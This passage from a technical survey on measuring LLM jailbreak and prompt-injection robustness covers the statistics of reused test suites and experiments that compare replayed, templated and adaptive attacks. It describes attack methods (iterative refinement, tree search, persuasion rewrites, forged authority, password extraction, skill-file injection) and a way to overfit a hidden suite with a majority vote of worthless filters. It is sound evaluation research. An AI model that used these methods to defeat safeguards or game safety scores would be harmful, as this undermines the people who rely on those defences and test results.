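$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough, however long the traffic continues. If $d$ is infinite, no fixed sample size is enough. For traffic fixed in advance, the same formula holds with the VC dimension in place of $d$.

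They also prove that a collection has finite Littlestone dimension $d$ exactly when a learner can predict membership in its categories with regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$. The best achievable regret is then of order $\sqrt{dT}$. For $K$ filters, $d$ is at most $\log_2 K$, so this recovers the Hedge bound up to a constant.

A colouring game in the proof connects sampling and regret. The proof compares the $k$ reviewed messages with another $k$ that the adversary does not know about. This reduces the problem to $2k$ messages, and a coin toss colours each one red or blue. The adversary sees each colour before sending the next message, and tries to create a category with many more messages of one colour than the other. Alon and colleagues show that the largest imbalance is of order $\sqrt{dk}$. Dividing by $k$ gives a sampling error of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, which falls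 to $\varepsilon$ when $k$ is of order $d/\varepsilon^2$.

A learner that tries to predict the colours is wrong half of the time on average, because the colours are random. A rule that predicts red for every message in one category and blue for every other message beats the learner, on average, by the surplus of red over blue messages in that category. The learner's regret against the best such rule is therefore the largest surplus in any category, which is the same imbalance that makes a sample unrepresentative.

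### Why a secret suite is safe from this attack

The adversary in the sampling game succeeds by changing the traffic while the developer is still sampling it. If testers drew a secret suite before the test began, attackers can no longer influence what it contains. If the draw was also random, the ordinary confidence limits apply to the population the testers sampled, but secrecy does not extend those limits to any other population.

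### Fitting a suite by chance

A developer who uses a secret suite's scores to choose the next version of a defence can undermine the suite without seeing any of its prompts. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) began the formal study of this problem in *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*. An analyst has $n$ random samples from a population, asks for the average of some function over them, and chooses the next function after seeing the answer. They studied how many functions the analyst can choose this way while the sample averages stay close to the true averages. In a security test, the function is 1 when a given version of the defence fails on a prompt and 0 otherwise, so its average is a failure rate.

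If the developer chooses all $k$ versions before seeing any score, then by Hoeffding's inequality the probability that any of the $k$ scores is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. With 40 versions and 1,000 prompts, all the scores are within 0.061 of the true rates with 95% confidence. The error is of order $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$.

A developer who uses the scores can produce much larger errors. Suppose a hidden suite contains 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts, and a filter's score is the share that it classifies correctly. The developer writes 40 worthless filters. Each computes a different checksum of the text and blocks the prompt if the result is odd. Their true accuracy is 50%, but their scores on the suite will typically differ from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points. The developer then does the following:

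1. Submit all 40 filters and record their scores.
2. Reverse every filter that scored below 50%, so that it blocks what it used to allow.
3. Build a final filter that follows the majority vote of the 40.

After the reversals, each filter is right on about 51.3% of the suite. The vote combines these small advantages, so the final filter scores about 56% on the suite, but it is still right only half the time on new prompts.

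The error from combining scores in this way is of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, or 0.20 for 40 filters and 1,000 prompts. This estimate omits constants, which matter at this size because the vote gains only about 0.06. The table compares the orders of magnitude with the expected gains for a suite of 1,000 prompts. As the number of filters increases, the gain from choosing the single luckiest filter grows very slowly, while the gain from the vote soon becomes serious.

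| Filters scored | $\sqrt{\ln k/n}$ | Gain from picking the luckiest filter | $\sqrt{k/n}$ | Gain from the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 400 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 |

In a similar example from Dwork and colleagues, an analyst combines $d$ meaningless measurements into a linear model. The model's average correlation with the data appears to be $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\sqrt{d/n}$, or 0.16 for 40 measurements and 1,000 samples, although the true value is zero.

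This requires very little adaptivity, because the developer can write all 40 filters beforehand and only the final vote depends on their scores. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) describes this as a relatively weak form of adaptivity. An honest developer could do something similar by trying 40 changes to a system prompt and keeping all that improved the score.

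Suites with more than two possible answers per prompt are harder to overfit. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019) shows that with $m$ possible answers, $k$ scores and $n$ prompts, the largest achievable error is of the order of the larger of $\sqrt{k/(mn)}$ and $k/n$, up to logarithmic factors. If the filter had to name one of ten hazards instead of answering yes or no, this error for 40 scores and 1,000 prompts would drop from 0.20 to about 0.06.

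A counting argument limits how much the developer can overfit to the suite when they see only total scores. A score on 1,000 prompts can take 1,001 values. If the developer follows a fixed rule for choosing the next version, the first 39 scores can lead to at most $1{,}001^{39}$ different final versions. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to all of them gives a margin of 0.37 for 40 versions. This guarantee is weak, but it holds for any such rule.

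No such guarantee holds if the developer sees the result for each prompt. Running any filter once then reveals the right answer for all 1,000 prompts, because the developer knows what the filter did and whether it was correct. If the developer can also read the prompts, a later version can memorize them, as can happen with defences trained on known attacks.

### The reusable holdout

Testers can make scores more reliable by revealing less. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, present an algorithm called Thresholdout for this purpose. Applied to attack suites, it would need a practice suite that the developer can use freely and a secret holdout suite from the same population. The testers set a threshold $T$ and a budget $B$, and then handle each version as follows:

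1. Compute the version's attack success rate on both suites.
2. Compare the difference between the two rates with $T$ plus a small amount of random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, report the rate on the practice suite.
4. If the difference is larger, report the rate on the holdout suite with some noise added, and reduce $B$ by one.
5. Stop answering when the budget reaches zero.

The developer learns only that the two rates agree when they do, and the noise hides the effect of any single prompt when they differ. Hiding individual effects in this way is a form of differential privacy, a standard originally developed to protect individuals in a database. If replacing one prompt hardly changes what the developer sees, it also hardly changes which version the developer tries next, so the developer cannot fit the defence closely to the holdout prompts.

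Dwork and colleagues tested Thresholdout on artificial data, with 10,000 examples each in the training and holdout sets and 10,000 attributes, all unrelated to the labels. The analyst selected 500 attributes that appeared to predict the labels in both sets and combined them into a classifier. With an ordinary holdout set, the classifier appeared more than 63% accurate on both sets, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed within about four percentage points of the true accuracy. In a second experiment, 20 attributes were related to the labels, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout.

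In theory, the number of versions Thresholdout can score grows exponentially with the size of the holdout suite, as long as the number of overfitted versions grows more slowly than the square of that size. But the constants in the proof are large. For 40 versions, a margin of 0.1, 95% confidence and a budget of one, the theorem requires about 1.24 million holdout prompts. Testers could get the same margin from 40 fresh suites of 369 prompts each, or fewer than 15,000 prompts in total. Dwork and colleagues say the theoretical settings are not meant for direct use, and they used less demanding ones in their experiments. Thresholdout is therefore a sensible precaution for attack suites of a few hundred prompts, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee at that size.

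### Reporting only clear improvements

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler method for competition leaderboards. The organiser reports a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. Suppose a developer's best attack success rate so far is 12% and the margin is two points. A new version with a rate of 11% is reported as 12%, while one with a rate of 8% is reported as 8%. The developer therefore cannot collect the small chance differences that the voting procedure exploits.

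With this method, the error in the best score is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, so it hardly depends on the number of submissions. Because of the cube root, however, a small error requires many samples. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that an error of 0.01 would need about a million. It also points out that an entrant can defeat the method by opening a new account for each submission, since every account starts without a previous best. Several teams in one company could have the same effect if they submit separately and share their scores.

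### Limits on answering many adaptive queries

Exact averages can support only on the order of $n$ adaptive queries. Dwork and colleagues showed in their first paper that adding independent noise to each answer raises this limit to about $n^2$. Later researchers found that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do much better in general. Slow algorithms can answer exponentially many queries if the population is not too large, but they take too long to be practical.

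The noise is essential against the strongest analysts. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that an analyst with unlimited computing power can make any deterministic method fail after on the order of $n\log n$ queries. In the simplest version of their argument, the analyst lists every sample consistent with the answers so far, then chooses a query for which any accurate answer will rule out a large share of the list. If testers had drawn 1,000 prompts from a known pool of a million, and each query halved the list, about 20,000 queries would identify the suite. The analyst could then submit a filter that blocks the attacks in the suite and no others.

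Cohen and colleagues show that a deterministic method can still handle about $n^2$ queries from analysts with realistic computing power if it uses the sample itself to generate numbers that look random. A leaderboard that reports exact scores does not generate such numbers.

*A Minimax Theory for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2016) proves that even with the best possible way of releasing answers, $k$ adaptive steps increase the worst-case squared error by a factor of at least order $\sqrt{k}$. For 40 steps, this is a factor of about 6.3, or about 2.5 for the error itself.

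### Are real developers worst-case analysts?

These bounds assume an analyst who is trying to make the scores misleading. *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023) gives the usual reason, which is that a method that works against such an analyst works against everyone. But the resulting error margins may be far too wide for ordinary developers, who want a defence that works.

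Some hardness proofs also assume that the analyst knows more about the population than the other player does. This is unrealistic here, because a developer who already knew the true failure rates would not need a test suite. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) instead studies a game in which the analyst has no such advantage.

*Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) models analysts whose knowledge changes according to regular rules as answers come in. Depending on those rules, the error bounds lie between those for choices fixed in advance and those for full adaptivity. The model includes standard training methods such as gradient descent, so the model may explain why these methods overfit less than the worst case suggests.

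Successive versions of a defence also tend to fail on the same prompts, so each new score gives less information than one for an unrelated filter would. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) derives smaller errors from this similarity, in one case reducing the error from order $\sqrt{k/n}$ to order $\sqrt{\sqrt{k}/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $k = 40$ versions and $n = 1{,}000$ prompts, that is a drop from 0.20 to 0.08.

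Evidence from machine learning competitions is mixed. Dwork and colleagues report that final scores on Kaggle, a competition platform, often show significant overfitting to the test set used during the contest. But Blum and Hardt found little overfitting in the submissions to one Kaggle competition, and the leaderboard's errors were mostly within the range expected by chance. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that once information from a test set has reached the modeller, it can never again be a true test set in the strictest sense, but adds that worst-case analyses may be too conservative.

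Low overfitting in Kaggle competitions is weak evidence that developers who test against a public attack suite will overfit little, because entrants usually see only a total score, while these developers see every prompt and result.

### Fresh, hidden and rotating test sets

The safest practice is to draw a fresh suite for every version. Hoeffding's inequality then applies to each score, however the developer chose the version. However, 40 versions need 40 suites. Dwork and colleagues note that fresh data is usually expensive and often impractical to collect, which is why people reuse test sets.

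Using a hidden suite takes fewer resources. Secrecy prevents the developer from training on the prompts, but the developer still learns something about them from every reported score. Kaggle limits how often entrants can submit and, to some extent, how precise the scores are. It also uses one part of the hidden data for the public leaderboard and another for the final ranking. The final part gives a sound result because nobody has received scores from it before. A developer who uses those results to plan the next release is starting to reuse that part too.

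Rotation lies between the two. Testers keep one suite for a batch of versions and replace it before the developer uses the scores to design the next batch. Within a batch, the versions do not depend on the suite, so the smaller error bound applies. The table shows the margins that Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95% confidence for 40 versions at once.

| Test sets | Total prompts | Margin |
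|---|---|---|
| One suite, with all versions chosen before any scores | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| One hidden suite, with each version chosen after seeing earlier total scores | 1,000 | 0.37 |
| Four suites in rotation, with ten versions tested on each | 1,000 | 0.12 |
| A fresh suite of 25 prompts for each version | 1,000 | 0.38 |
| A fresh suite of 1,000 prompts for each version | 40,000 | 0.06 |

Splitting 1,000 prompts into 40 tiny suites gives no better guarantee than reusing the whole hidden suite, because each tiny suite gives an imprecise estimate. Rotating through four suites gives a much better guarantee with the same number of prompts. The error margins assume that testers drew the prompts at random, and actual errors may be much smaller.

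To rotate suites on a schedule, testers must know when the developer has started to use the scores. Dwork and colleagues' EffectiveRounds algorithm removes this requirement. It keeps several suites for scoring and one for detecting overfitting, and moves to the next scoring suite only when scores on the current one differ too much from scores on the detection suite. The number of prompts required is proportional to the number of times overfitting occurs and to the logarithm of the number of versions. The constants are large, as they are for Thresholdout. With four scoring suites, 40 versions and a margin of 0.1, the stated guarantee would take about four million prompts.

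Testers can compare scores across a rotation only if every new suite comes from the same population as the old one. Attack techniques change, so a suite that includes the latest ones may give a higher success rate against an unchanged defence. If testers keep to the old population, the scores remain comparable but are less informative about current attackers.

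## Controlled comparisons of replayed and live attacks

A live attacker usually has several advantages over a recorded list of attacks. It may get more tries, learn from the target's replies, and know from the start which model it faces and what has worked against it. *MT-JailBench* warns that one multi-turn attack may beat another because it has better prompts, makes better decisions about what to do next, or simply has a larger search budget. Comparisons of static and adaptive attacks have the same problem. To measure the effect of feedback, experimenters have to give both attackers the same number of tries and the same prior knowledge.

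### One round and fifteen rounds

Jain and colleagues built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. Each scenario gives the defending model a job and lets the attacking model write one piece of text the defender will read. A program then checks the defender's output. In one scenario, the defender decides which papers a conference accepts, and the attacker writes a rebuttal to the reviewers. The attacker wins if the defender accepts a paper whose scores are too low. In another, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context and must not reveal it. Eleven scenarios test indirect injection, six test leaks of private data, and the other four cover unsafe output, software supply chains and the extraction of hidden instructions.

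Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender. Each of the nine pairings fought five battles per scenario, for a total of 945. A battle lasted up to 15 rounds and stopped at the first successful attack, and only the attacker remembered earlier rounds. The table shows the share of battles that the attacker had won by a given round.

| Rounds allowed | Opus 4.6 defending | GPT-5.4 defending | Gemini 2.5 Pro defending | All battles |
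|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

The rates were still rising at round 15, so a longer contest would probably have produced more successes. In a conference abstract for the same work, Jain and colleagues give a slightly higher range for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

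The table does not show how much feedback helped, because a longer battle gives the attacker more tries as well as more information. Only three of the 945 battles ended in the first round. The 95% confidence interval for that rate extends up to 0.9%, and 15 independent tries at 0.9% each would succeed at least once in about 13% of battles. Repetition alone could therefore explain the whole rise to 11.4%. The first round also differs from a static suite because the attacking model writes a new message for each battle.

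Opus won 53 of its 315 battles as the attacker, Gemini won 38 and GPT-5.4 won 17. Against each defender, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best single attacker, but they also used three times as many battles. A live success rate therefore depends on the attacker and its budget as well as the target.

Results for single scenarios are imprecise. With five battles per pairing, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate as high as 43%. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the scenarios with the widest gaps, with 60 new battles per defender. In the password scenario, Opus had lost 9 of 15 battles and the other two defenders one each. In the repeat, Opus lost 30 of 60, GPT-5.4 lost 6 and Gemini lost 3. In the conference scenario, Gemini lost 8 of 15 battles and then 26 of 60, while the other two lost one battle between them.

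The overall ranking of Opus and GPT-5.4 is much less certain. Opus lost 25 battles and GPT-5.4 lost 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Under a broader check that searches the whole output for protected text, Opus lost 48 and GPT-5.4 lost 34. In one scenario, this check raises the number of successful attacks from 0 to 24 out of 45 battles. In some of the additional successes, the output only repeats text that the attacker had supplied, so neither count is clearly right.

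### Equal tries, with and without history

To separate the effect of feedback from that of repetition, Jain and colleagues gave every attacker 15 attempts in the smaller experiment mentioned earlier. Attackers with their history succeeded 13 times in 36, and attackers without it never succeeded. The 95% upper limit on the success rate without history is 9.6%, far below the 36% with it.

This is the strongest evidence in the benchmark that history matters, but it comes from three scenarios, two attackers and two defenders, with three battles per combination in each condition. Opus won 11 of its 18 battles with history and GPT-5.4 won 2 of 18, so the benefit may depend on how well the attacker uses the information. In two of the 13 wins, the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, which is arguably not a failure. Excluding those two, the attackers won 11 battles with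 history and none without it.

The attackers without history could see neither the target's replies nor their own earlier messages. They may therefore have sent 15 versions of the same idea, whereas a static suite can contain 15 different ones. The experiment measures the combined benefit of seeing the replies and the earlier messages. A third group of attackers that could see their own messages but not the replies would show how much of that benefit came from avoiding repetition and how much from learning about the target.

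*Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of learning in a different way, by comparing a small language model with and without training to write messages that make a target misbehave. The training rewarded the model whenever it succeeded. On a list of 574 harmful outputs, the untrained model succeeded in 1.7% to 6.8% of cases, depending on which of five targets it faced. After training to write a single message, it succeeded in 59.5% to 96.0%. Both versions had the same instructions, so the gain came from the feedback the model received while practicing against the target. That practice took a few thousand queries, which the success rate does not count, so the two attackers did not have equal query budgets.

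Huang and colleagues also compared the trained attacker with static test conversations from published benchmarks, on two tasks that involve errors rather than harmful content. The percentages are averages over the five targets.

| Failure tested | Number of test cases | Static conversations | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model withdraws a correct answer when the user objects | 73 | 4% | 45% |
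| The model forgets a preference that the user stated earlier | 20 | 25% | 19% |

The static conversations exposed almost no withdrawn answers in four of the five models, but they exposed more forgotten preferences than the trained attacker did. Although that difference could easily be chance with only 20 cases, it contradicts the abstract's statement that static methods found few or no failures. The averages are also biased towards the trained attacker, because they use the better of its two versions for each target, chosen after the results were known.

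Training usually led the attacker to settle on one pattern that worked on many cases. When Huang and colleagues trained it on a single conversation, it still succeeded about 30% of the time across the whole set of 73. Someone could save such a pattern and replay it without further learning.

### Replaying attacks that once worked

Jain and colleagues tested how well successful attacks work when replayed without further adaptation. From the 945 battles, they took every success that met a stricter scoring rule and had a complete record of the attacker's inputs. This left 62 input sequences, of which 12 had beaten Opus, 12 GPT-5.4 and 38 Gemini. They replayed each sequence three times against each of the three models, for 558 trials in total. Every input went to a fresh session, and a trial stopped at the first success.

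| Sequence originally beat | Replayed on Opus 4.6 | Replayed on GPT-5.4 | Replayed on Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 16 of 36 (44%) | 5 of 36 (14%) | 3 of 36 (8%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 of 36 (3%) | 25 of 36 (69%) | 26 of 36 (72%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 of 114 (3%) | 6 of 114 (5%) | 84 of 114 (74%) |

The sequences worked in 125 of 186 trials (67.2%) against the model they had originally beaten. The attackers had used feedback to find these attacks, but most then worked without it. This fits the argument that an attacker who already knows a fixed target gains little by reacting.

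The other third of the trials failed although the target was nominally the same. The collection included only sequences that had succeeded once, and some of those successes were lucky. A developer who replayed such a collection on a new model and saw a success rate of 67% might report that the new model was a third safer, when the old model would have scored the same. Testers can avoid this mistake by replaying the collection on the old model too. Providers may also have updated their models between the original battles and the replay, and Jain and colleagues could not verify which revisions they were using.

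Transfer to the other two models succeeded in 44 of 372 trials, or 11.8%, with a 95% interval from 7.3% to 17.2%. The interval comes from resampling whole sequences, because trials from the same sequence are not independent. More than half of the successful transfers were attacks found against GPT-5.4 and replayed on Gemini, which worked in 72% of trials. Without those trials, the transfer rate is 5.4%. Attacks found against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 5% of trials.

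The overall rate also depends on how many sequences came from each model. Gemini supplied 38 of the 62, and its sequences transferred worst. Giving the three source models equal weight raises the transfer rate from 11.8% to 17.5% and lowers the rate on the original target from 67.2% to 62.5%.

The models seem to differ in the kind of attack they are vulnerable to as well as in overall strength. Gemini lost the most battles in the main experiment, so an attack that beat GPT-5.4 might often be more than strong enough to beat Gemini. But attacks that had beaten Opus rarely worked on Gemini. Opus was weakest at protecting the password, which Gemini usually kept secret, while Gemini was more easily deceived by forged instructions from someone in authority. A public competition's organisers have published a larger transfer matrix.

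The replay isolates the effect of changing the target with the inputs fixed, but it does not measure how much weaker a replay is than a live attack. That comparison requires replays of sequences found against other models, which succeeded in 2.7% of trials on Opus, 7.3% on GPT-5.4 and 40.3% on Gemini. Live attacks succeeded in 7.9%, 9.5% and 16.8% of battles, respectively. The replayed sequences come only from scenarios in which some model had already failed, while the live battles cover all 21, so the higher replay rate on Gemini does not show that replay is stronger than live attack. A fair test would run new live attacks on the same mix of scenarios as the replays.

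*Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* provides similar evidence for attacks that unfold within one conversation. When it replayed shortened conversations to the same model, about half of the original messages were enough on average to get as far as before (51% for the 111 successful five-turn attacks). More than half of the successful two-turn attacks needed only their final message. The model wrote new replies each time, so these attacks did not depend on it repeating its earlier answers. The figures may make the attacks look somewhat more robust than they are, because the experimenters tried several lengths and one lucky run at a short length was enough. They also do not measure how the attacks would fare against a different model.

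### When the target remembers

In most of these experiments, the attacker remembers earlier rounds and the target does not. Jain and colleagues varied whether the target remembers in 216 further battles, with Opus attacking all three models in three scenarios. They also varied whether the attacker was told that the target starts afresh each round or that it continues the same conversation, so the attacker was misinformed in two of the four conditions.

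| Attacker's instructions | Target starts afresh | Target remembers |
|---|---|---|
| Written for a target that starts afresh | 31 of 54 | 17 of 54 |
| Written for a target that remembers | 2 of 54 | 8 of 54 |

The top row is the comparison described earlier, in which only the target's memory changed. Most of the drop from 31 wins to 17 came from one scenario, in which the target extracts tasks from meeting notes and must leave out a certain account number. The attacker's wins in that scenario fell from 13 to 1 out of 18. They fell from 13 to 11 in the password scenario and stayed at 5 in the conference scenario. Each target had six battles per scenario in each condition, so the effect of memory in other settings is uncertain.

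The attacker's instructions made an even larger difference than memory. Against a target that started afresh, the wrong instructions cut the attacker's wins from 31 to 2. But against a target that remembered, the attacker did worse with correct instructions than with incorrect ones. A live attacker may therefore have a low success rate only because its instructions were bad.

Attackers may also do better by starting a new conversation than by continuing a failed one. *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons* gave an automated attack called X-Teaming five turns to elicit each of 159 harmful behaviours, and five more if it failed. Continuing the failed conversation raised the success rate by an average of 8.8 percentage points across six models, while starting a new one with only the messages needed to recover the attack's best progress raised it by 17.4 points. Both methods had the same number of additional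 turns, but finding those messages took extra replays, so the total number of queries differed.

### Choosing what to test

An adaptive tester can find more failures without writing better attacks, by spending more time on the subjects where a model is weak. *CART* (Zhang, Lv et al., 2026) describes a Microsoft Research system that does this. It first tests a broad range of risks, then returns more often to those that have produced failures. An attacking model also uses the results of earlier rounds to rewrite known test prompts in new contexts. For every target with a baseline, the system found a higher failure rate than replaying the original prompts.

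Suppose a model fails on 2% of the prompts in each of nine categories and 30% of those in a tenth. A suite with equal numbers from each category gives a failure rate of 4.8%. A tester who notices the weak category and spends the rest of the budget there will approach 30%, even with prompts from the same suite. Zhang and colleagues therefore say that their rates describe what the system discovers, not how often failures occur in use. Their comparison changes the wording, the mix of subjects and the use of feedback together, so it does not isolate the effect of any of the three. Sending the original prompts in the proportions the adaptive system chose would show how much the mix contributes.

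### Static templates and tree search

The largest comparison of static and adaptive attacks comes from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I). Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. There were four kinds of attack:

- Static templates disguise a request in six fixed ways, such as encoding it, splitting it up or wrapping it in role-play.
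- One-shot persuasion uses an attacking model to rewrite the request with techniques such as an appeal to authority, and sends the result once.
- Iterative refinement, the PAIR method, rewrites a prompt after each refusal, for up to 12 rounds in each of 8 parallel streams.
- Tree search develops several prompts at once, scores the replies and continues from the most promising ones.

A fast automatic scorer flagged possible successes during the attacks. Five models from different companies then judged the flagged answers, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four models rated the answer harmful.

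| Attack | What counts as one attempt | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static templates | One template applied to one request | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| One-shot persuasion | One request | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Iterative refinement | One request, with many prompts | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not tested |
| Tree search | One request, with many prompts | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

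The figures for iterative refinement cover only some of the requests. On Fable 5, the static templates succeeded in 17 of 46,956 attempts, or 0.036% (exact 95% confidence interval 0.021% to 0.058%). That estimate is very precise by the usual statistical standards, yet tree search succeeded against the same model on 393 of the 7,826 requests, or 5.02%. More attempts with the same templates would narrow the interval but not move it closer to 5%.

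The ratio of 5.02% to 0.036%, about 139, overstates the difference because each request appears six times in the static total and once in the tree-search total. The 17 static successes involved at most 17 different requests, or 0.22% of them. Tree search therefore succeeded on at least 23 times as many requests as the static templates on Fable 5. On Opus 4.8, where static templates succeeded 80 times and tree search 667 times, it succeeded on at least eight times as many.

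Tree search also had more tries. A search with Franco's settings (three levels, up to four surviving branches, three new prompts from each) can send 3, then 9, then 12 prompts, or 24 in total. But 24 independent tries with the static success rate on Fable 5 would succeed on less than 1% of requests. More tries with the same kind of prompt would therefore explain only a small part of the gap.

Feedback, too, is only part of the explanation. In an analysis by step, 247 of the 477 tree-search successes on Fable 5 came at the first step, as did 364 of 670 on Fable 5.1. In the usual form of tree search, the attacking model writes its first prompts before it has seen any reply. If that was true here, about half of the successes did not depend on feedback. The attacking model's ability to write a new, natural-sounding prompt for each request probably explains many of them. The adaptive attacks differ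 from the static templates in wording, number of tries and feedback, so the study does not isolate the value of adapting, though Franco concludes that adaptive attacks beat static ones decisively.

### Persuasion without feedback

On Fable 5.1, one-shot persuasion succeeded on 7.63% of requests without any feedback, close to the 8.75% for tree search. The prompts depended on the request and the attacking model, but not on Fable 5.1's responses, so testers could have written all 7,826 before the model existed and replayed them unchanged as a static suite. That suite would have found nearly as many failures as tree search on Fable 5.1, but fewer than a tenth as many on Fable 5.

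Comparing the two attacks on the same model shows how much feedback and additional tries together help the attacker, because persuasion had only one try per request. The gain was 1.1 percentage points on Fable 5.1, 4.6 on Fable 5 and 5.5 on Opus 4.8. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods also instruct the attacking model differently.

The result for Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret because Franco tested it with a newer attacking model than the one used against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The newer attacker may be more persuasive. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have improved every kind of attack by a similar amount, whereas persuasion became 18 times as successful and tree search became less than twice as successful. However, a new model could be much better at persuasion and only a little better at guiding a search. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle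 the question, but Franco has not done so.

The scorer that guided the tree search also changed. A separate language model scored the attacks on the two earlier models, while the attacking model scored its own results against Fable 5.1. The five judges confirmed 93.8% of the tree-search successes that the scorer flagged on Fable 5.1, compared with 59.9% on Fable 5. A scorer that flags only clear cases may miss other successes, and the judges see only the answers it flags. Tree search may therefore have succeeded more often on Fable 5.1 than the measured 8.75%.

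The models also differ in how often they return an empty answer. Across persuasion and tree search together, Opus 4.8 answered 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 answered 76.4% and Fable 5 answered 56.1%. Among answered attempts, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 12.1% on Fable 5.1 and 9.7% on Fable 5. Persuasion succeeded 3.1% of the time on Opus 4.8, 9.5% on Fable 5.1 and 0.7% on Fable 5. Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search therefore comes from not answering, but it still resists persuasion better than the other two models when it does answer.

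The success rates depend heavily on the judging rule. GPT-6 Astra Pro labeled 66.5% of the flagged answers harmful, while Gemini 3.8 Flash labeled 20.0% harmful. If all five judges had to agree, the combined success rate of persuasion and tree search would drop from 8.19% to 4.11% on Fable 5.1 and from 5.76% to 1.37% on Opus 4.8. Fable 5 is the most resistant of the three models under every version of the rule.

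### One template for all models or one for each

An attacker who never sees a reply during an attack can still benefit from knowing the target. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) measured this advantage using published records of attacks on five models. The attacks plant instructions in skill files, which tell an agent how to carry out particular tasks. Each attack uses one of six fixed templates, three of which appear in the records for all five models.

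Bhatti and Vaddina compared three ways of choosing a template. They chose templates using half of the recorded runs and measured success on the other half, repeating this with 200 random splits. This avoids the bias that comes from choosing an attack and scoring it on the same results.

| How the attacker chooses a template | Attack success rate per run |
|---|---|
| Always uses the most common template | 70.3% |
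| Chooses one template for all five models | 70.2% |
| Chooses a template for each model | 80.6% |

Choosing a single template for all models gained the attacker nothing, because the most common template was already the most successful. Choosing one for each model added about ten percentage points to the success rate. In all three cases, the attacker sends a fixed text and gets one try, so the comparison is designed to isolate the effect of knowing the target. The test runs repeat the attacks used to choose the templates, so the result does not measure how well the chosen templates would work on new tasks.

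The size of the gain is uncertain because the templates were not always run under the same conditions. Bhatti and Vaddina corrected for this by matching the runs by configuration. The gain was then 15 percentage points if every configuration had equal weight, but only 2 if configurations with more runs counted for more, and the smaller estimate is compatible with no gain. The gain also varied between models. Before matching, success rose from 54% to 96% on GPT-5.4-mini and fell slightly on GPT-4o, while the template stayed the same for two others.

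The effect on detection was more consistent. The records include whether an agent flagged the planted instructions as suspicious. GPT-5.4 flagged 3.0% of attacks when templates were chosen for each model, compared with 22.6% in the matched runs. A separate keyword search of the agent's own output showed a similar drop. None of the other four models flagged fewer attacks. A suite built around the most common template would therefore mislead a developer who relied on GPT-5.4 to report injections.

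The records for Claude Sonnet 4.6 show how much can depend on a single template. Four templates never succeeded in a total of 210 runs. If those runs were a random sample of attacks, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be 1.4%. The fifth template succeeded in 79 of 90 runs. The templates came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference, but all five were fixed texts that a static suite could have included.

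## Published defences attacked again

Experiments that match the two attackers' budgets estimate how much an attacker gains from feedback. Other researchers test whether a particular published defence works at all. They choose one with a low reported attack success rate, study how it works and build an attack to defeat it. They don't need to limit the attacker's tries or knowledge, because one effective attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness.

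The design comes from research on image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after tiny changes to it. Athalye and colleagues (2018) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke published defences by adapting known attacks to each one. Some defences had looked strong only because they hid the signal that standard attacks follow, and the classifiers were still just as easy to fool. Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers overlooked these lessons when they turned to language models and now test defences less thoroughly than image researchers did a decade ago.

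### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues, who presented their study at the USENIX Security conference in 2026, attacked twelve defences of four types:

- Prompting defences add instructions. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a prompt tuned against known attacks.
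- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that run alongside the model and block suspicious text.
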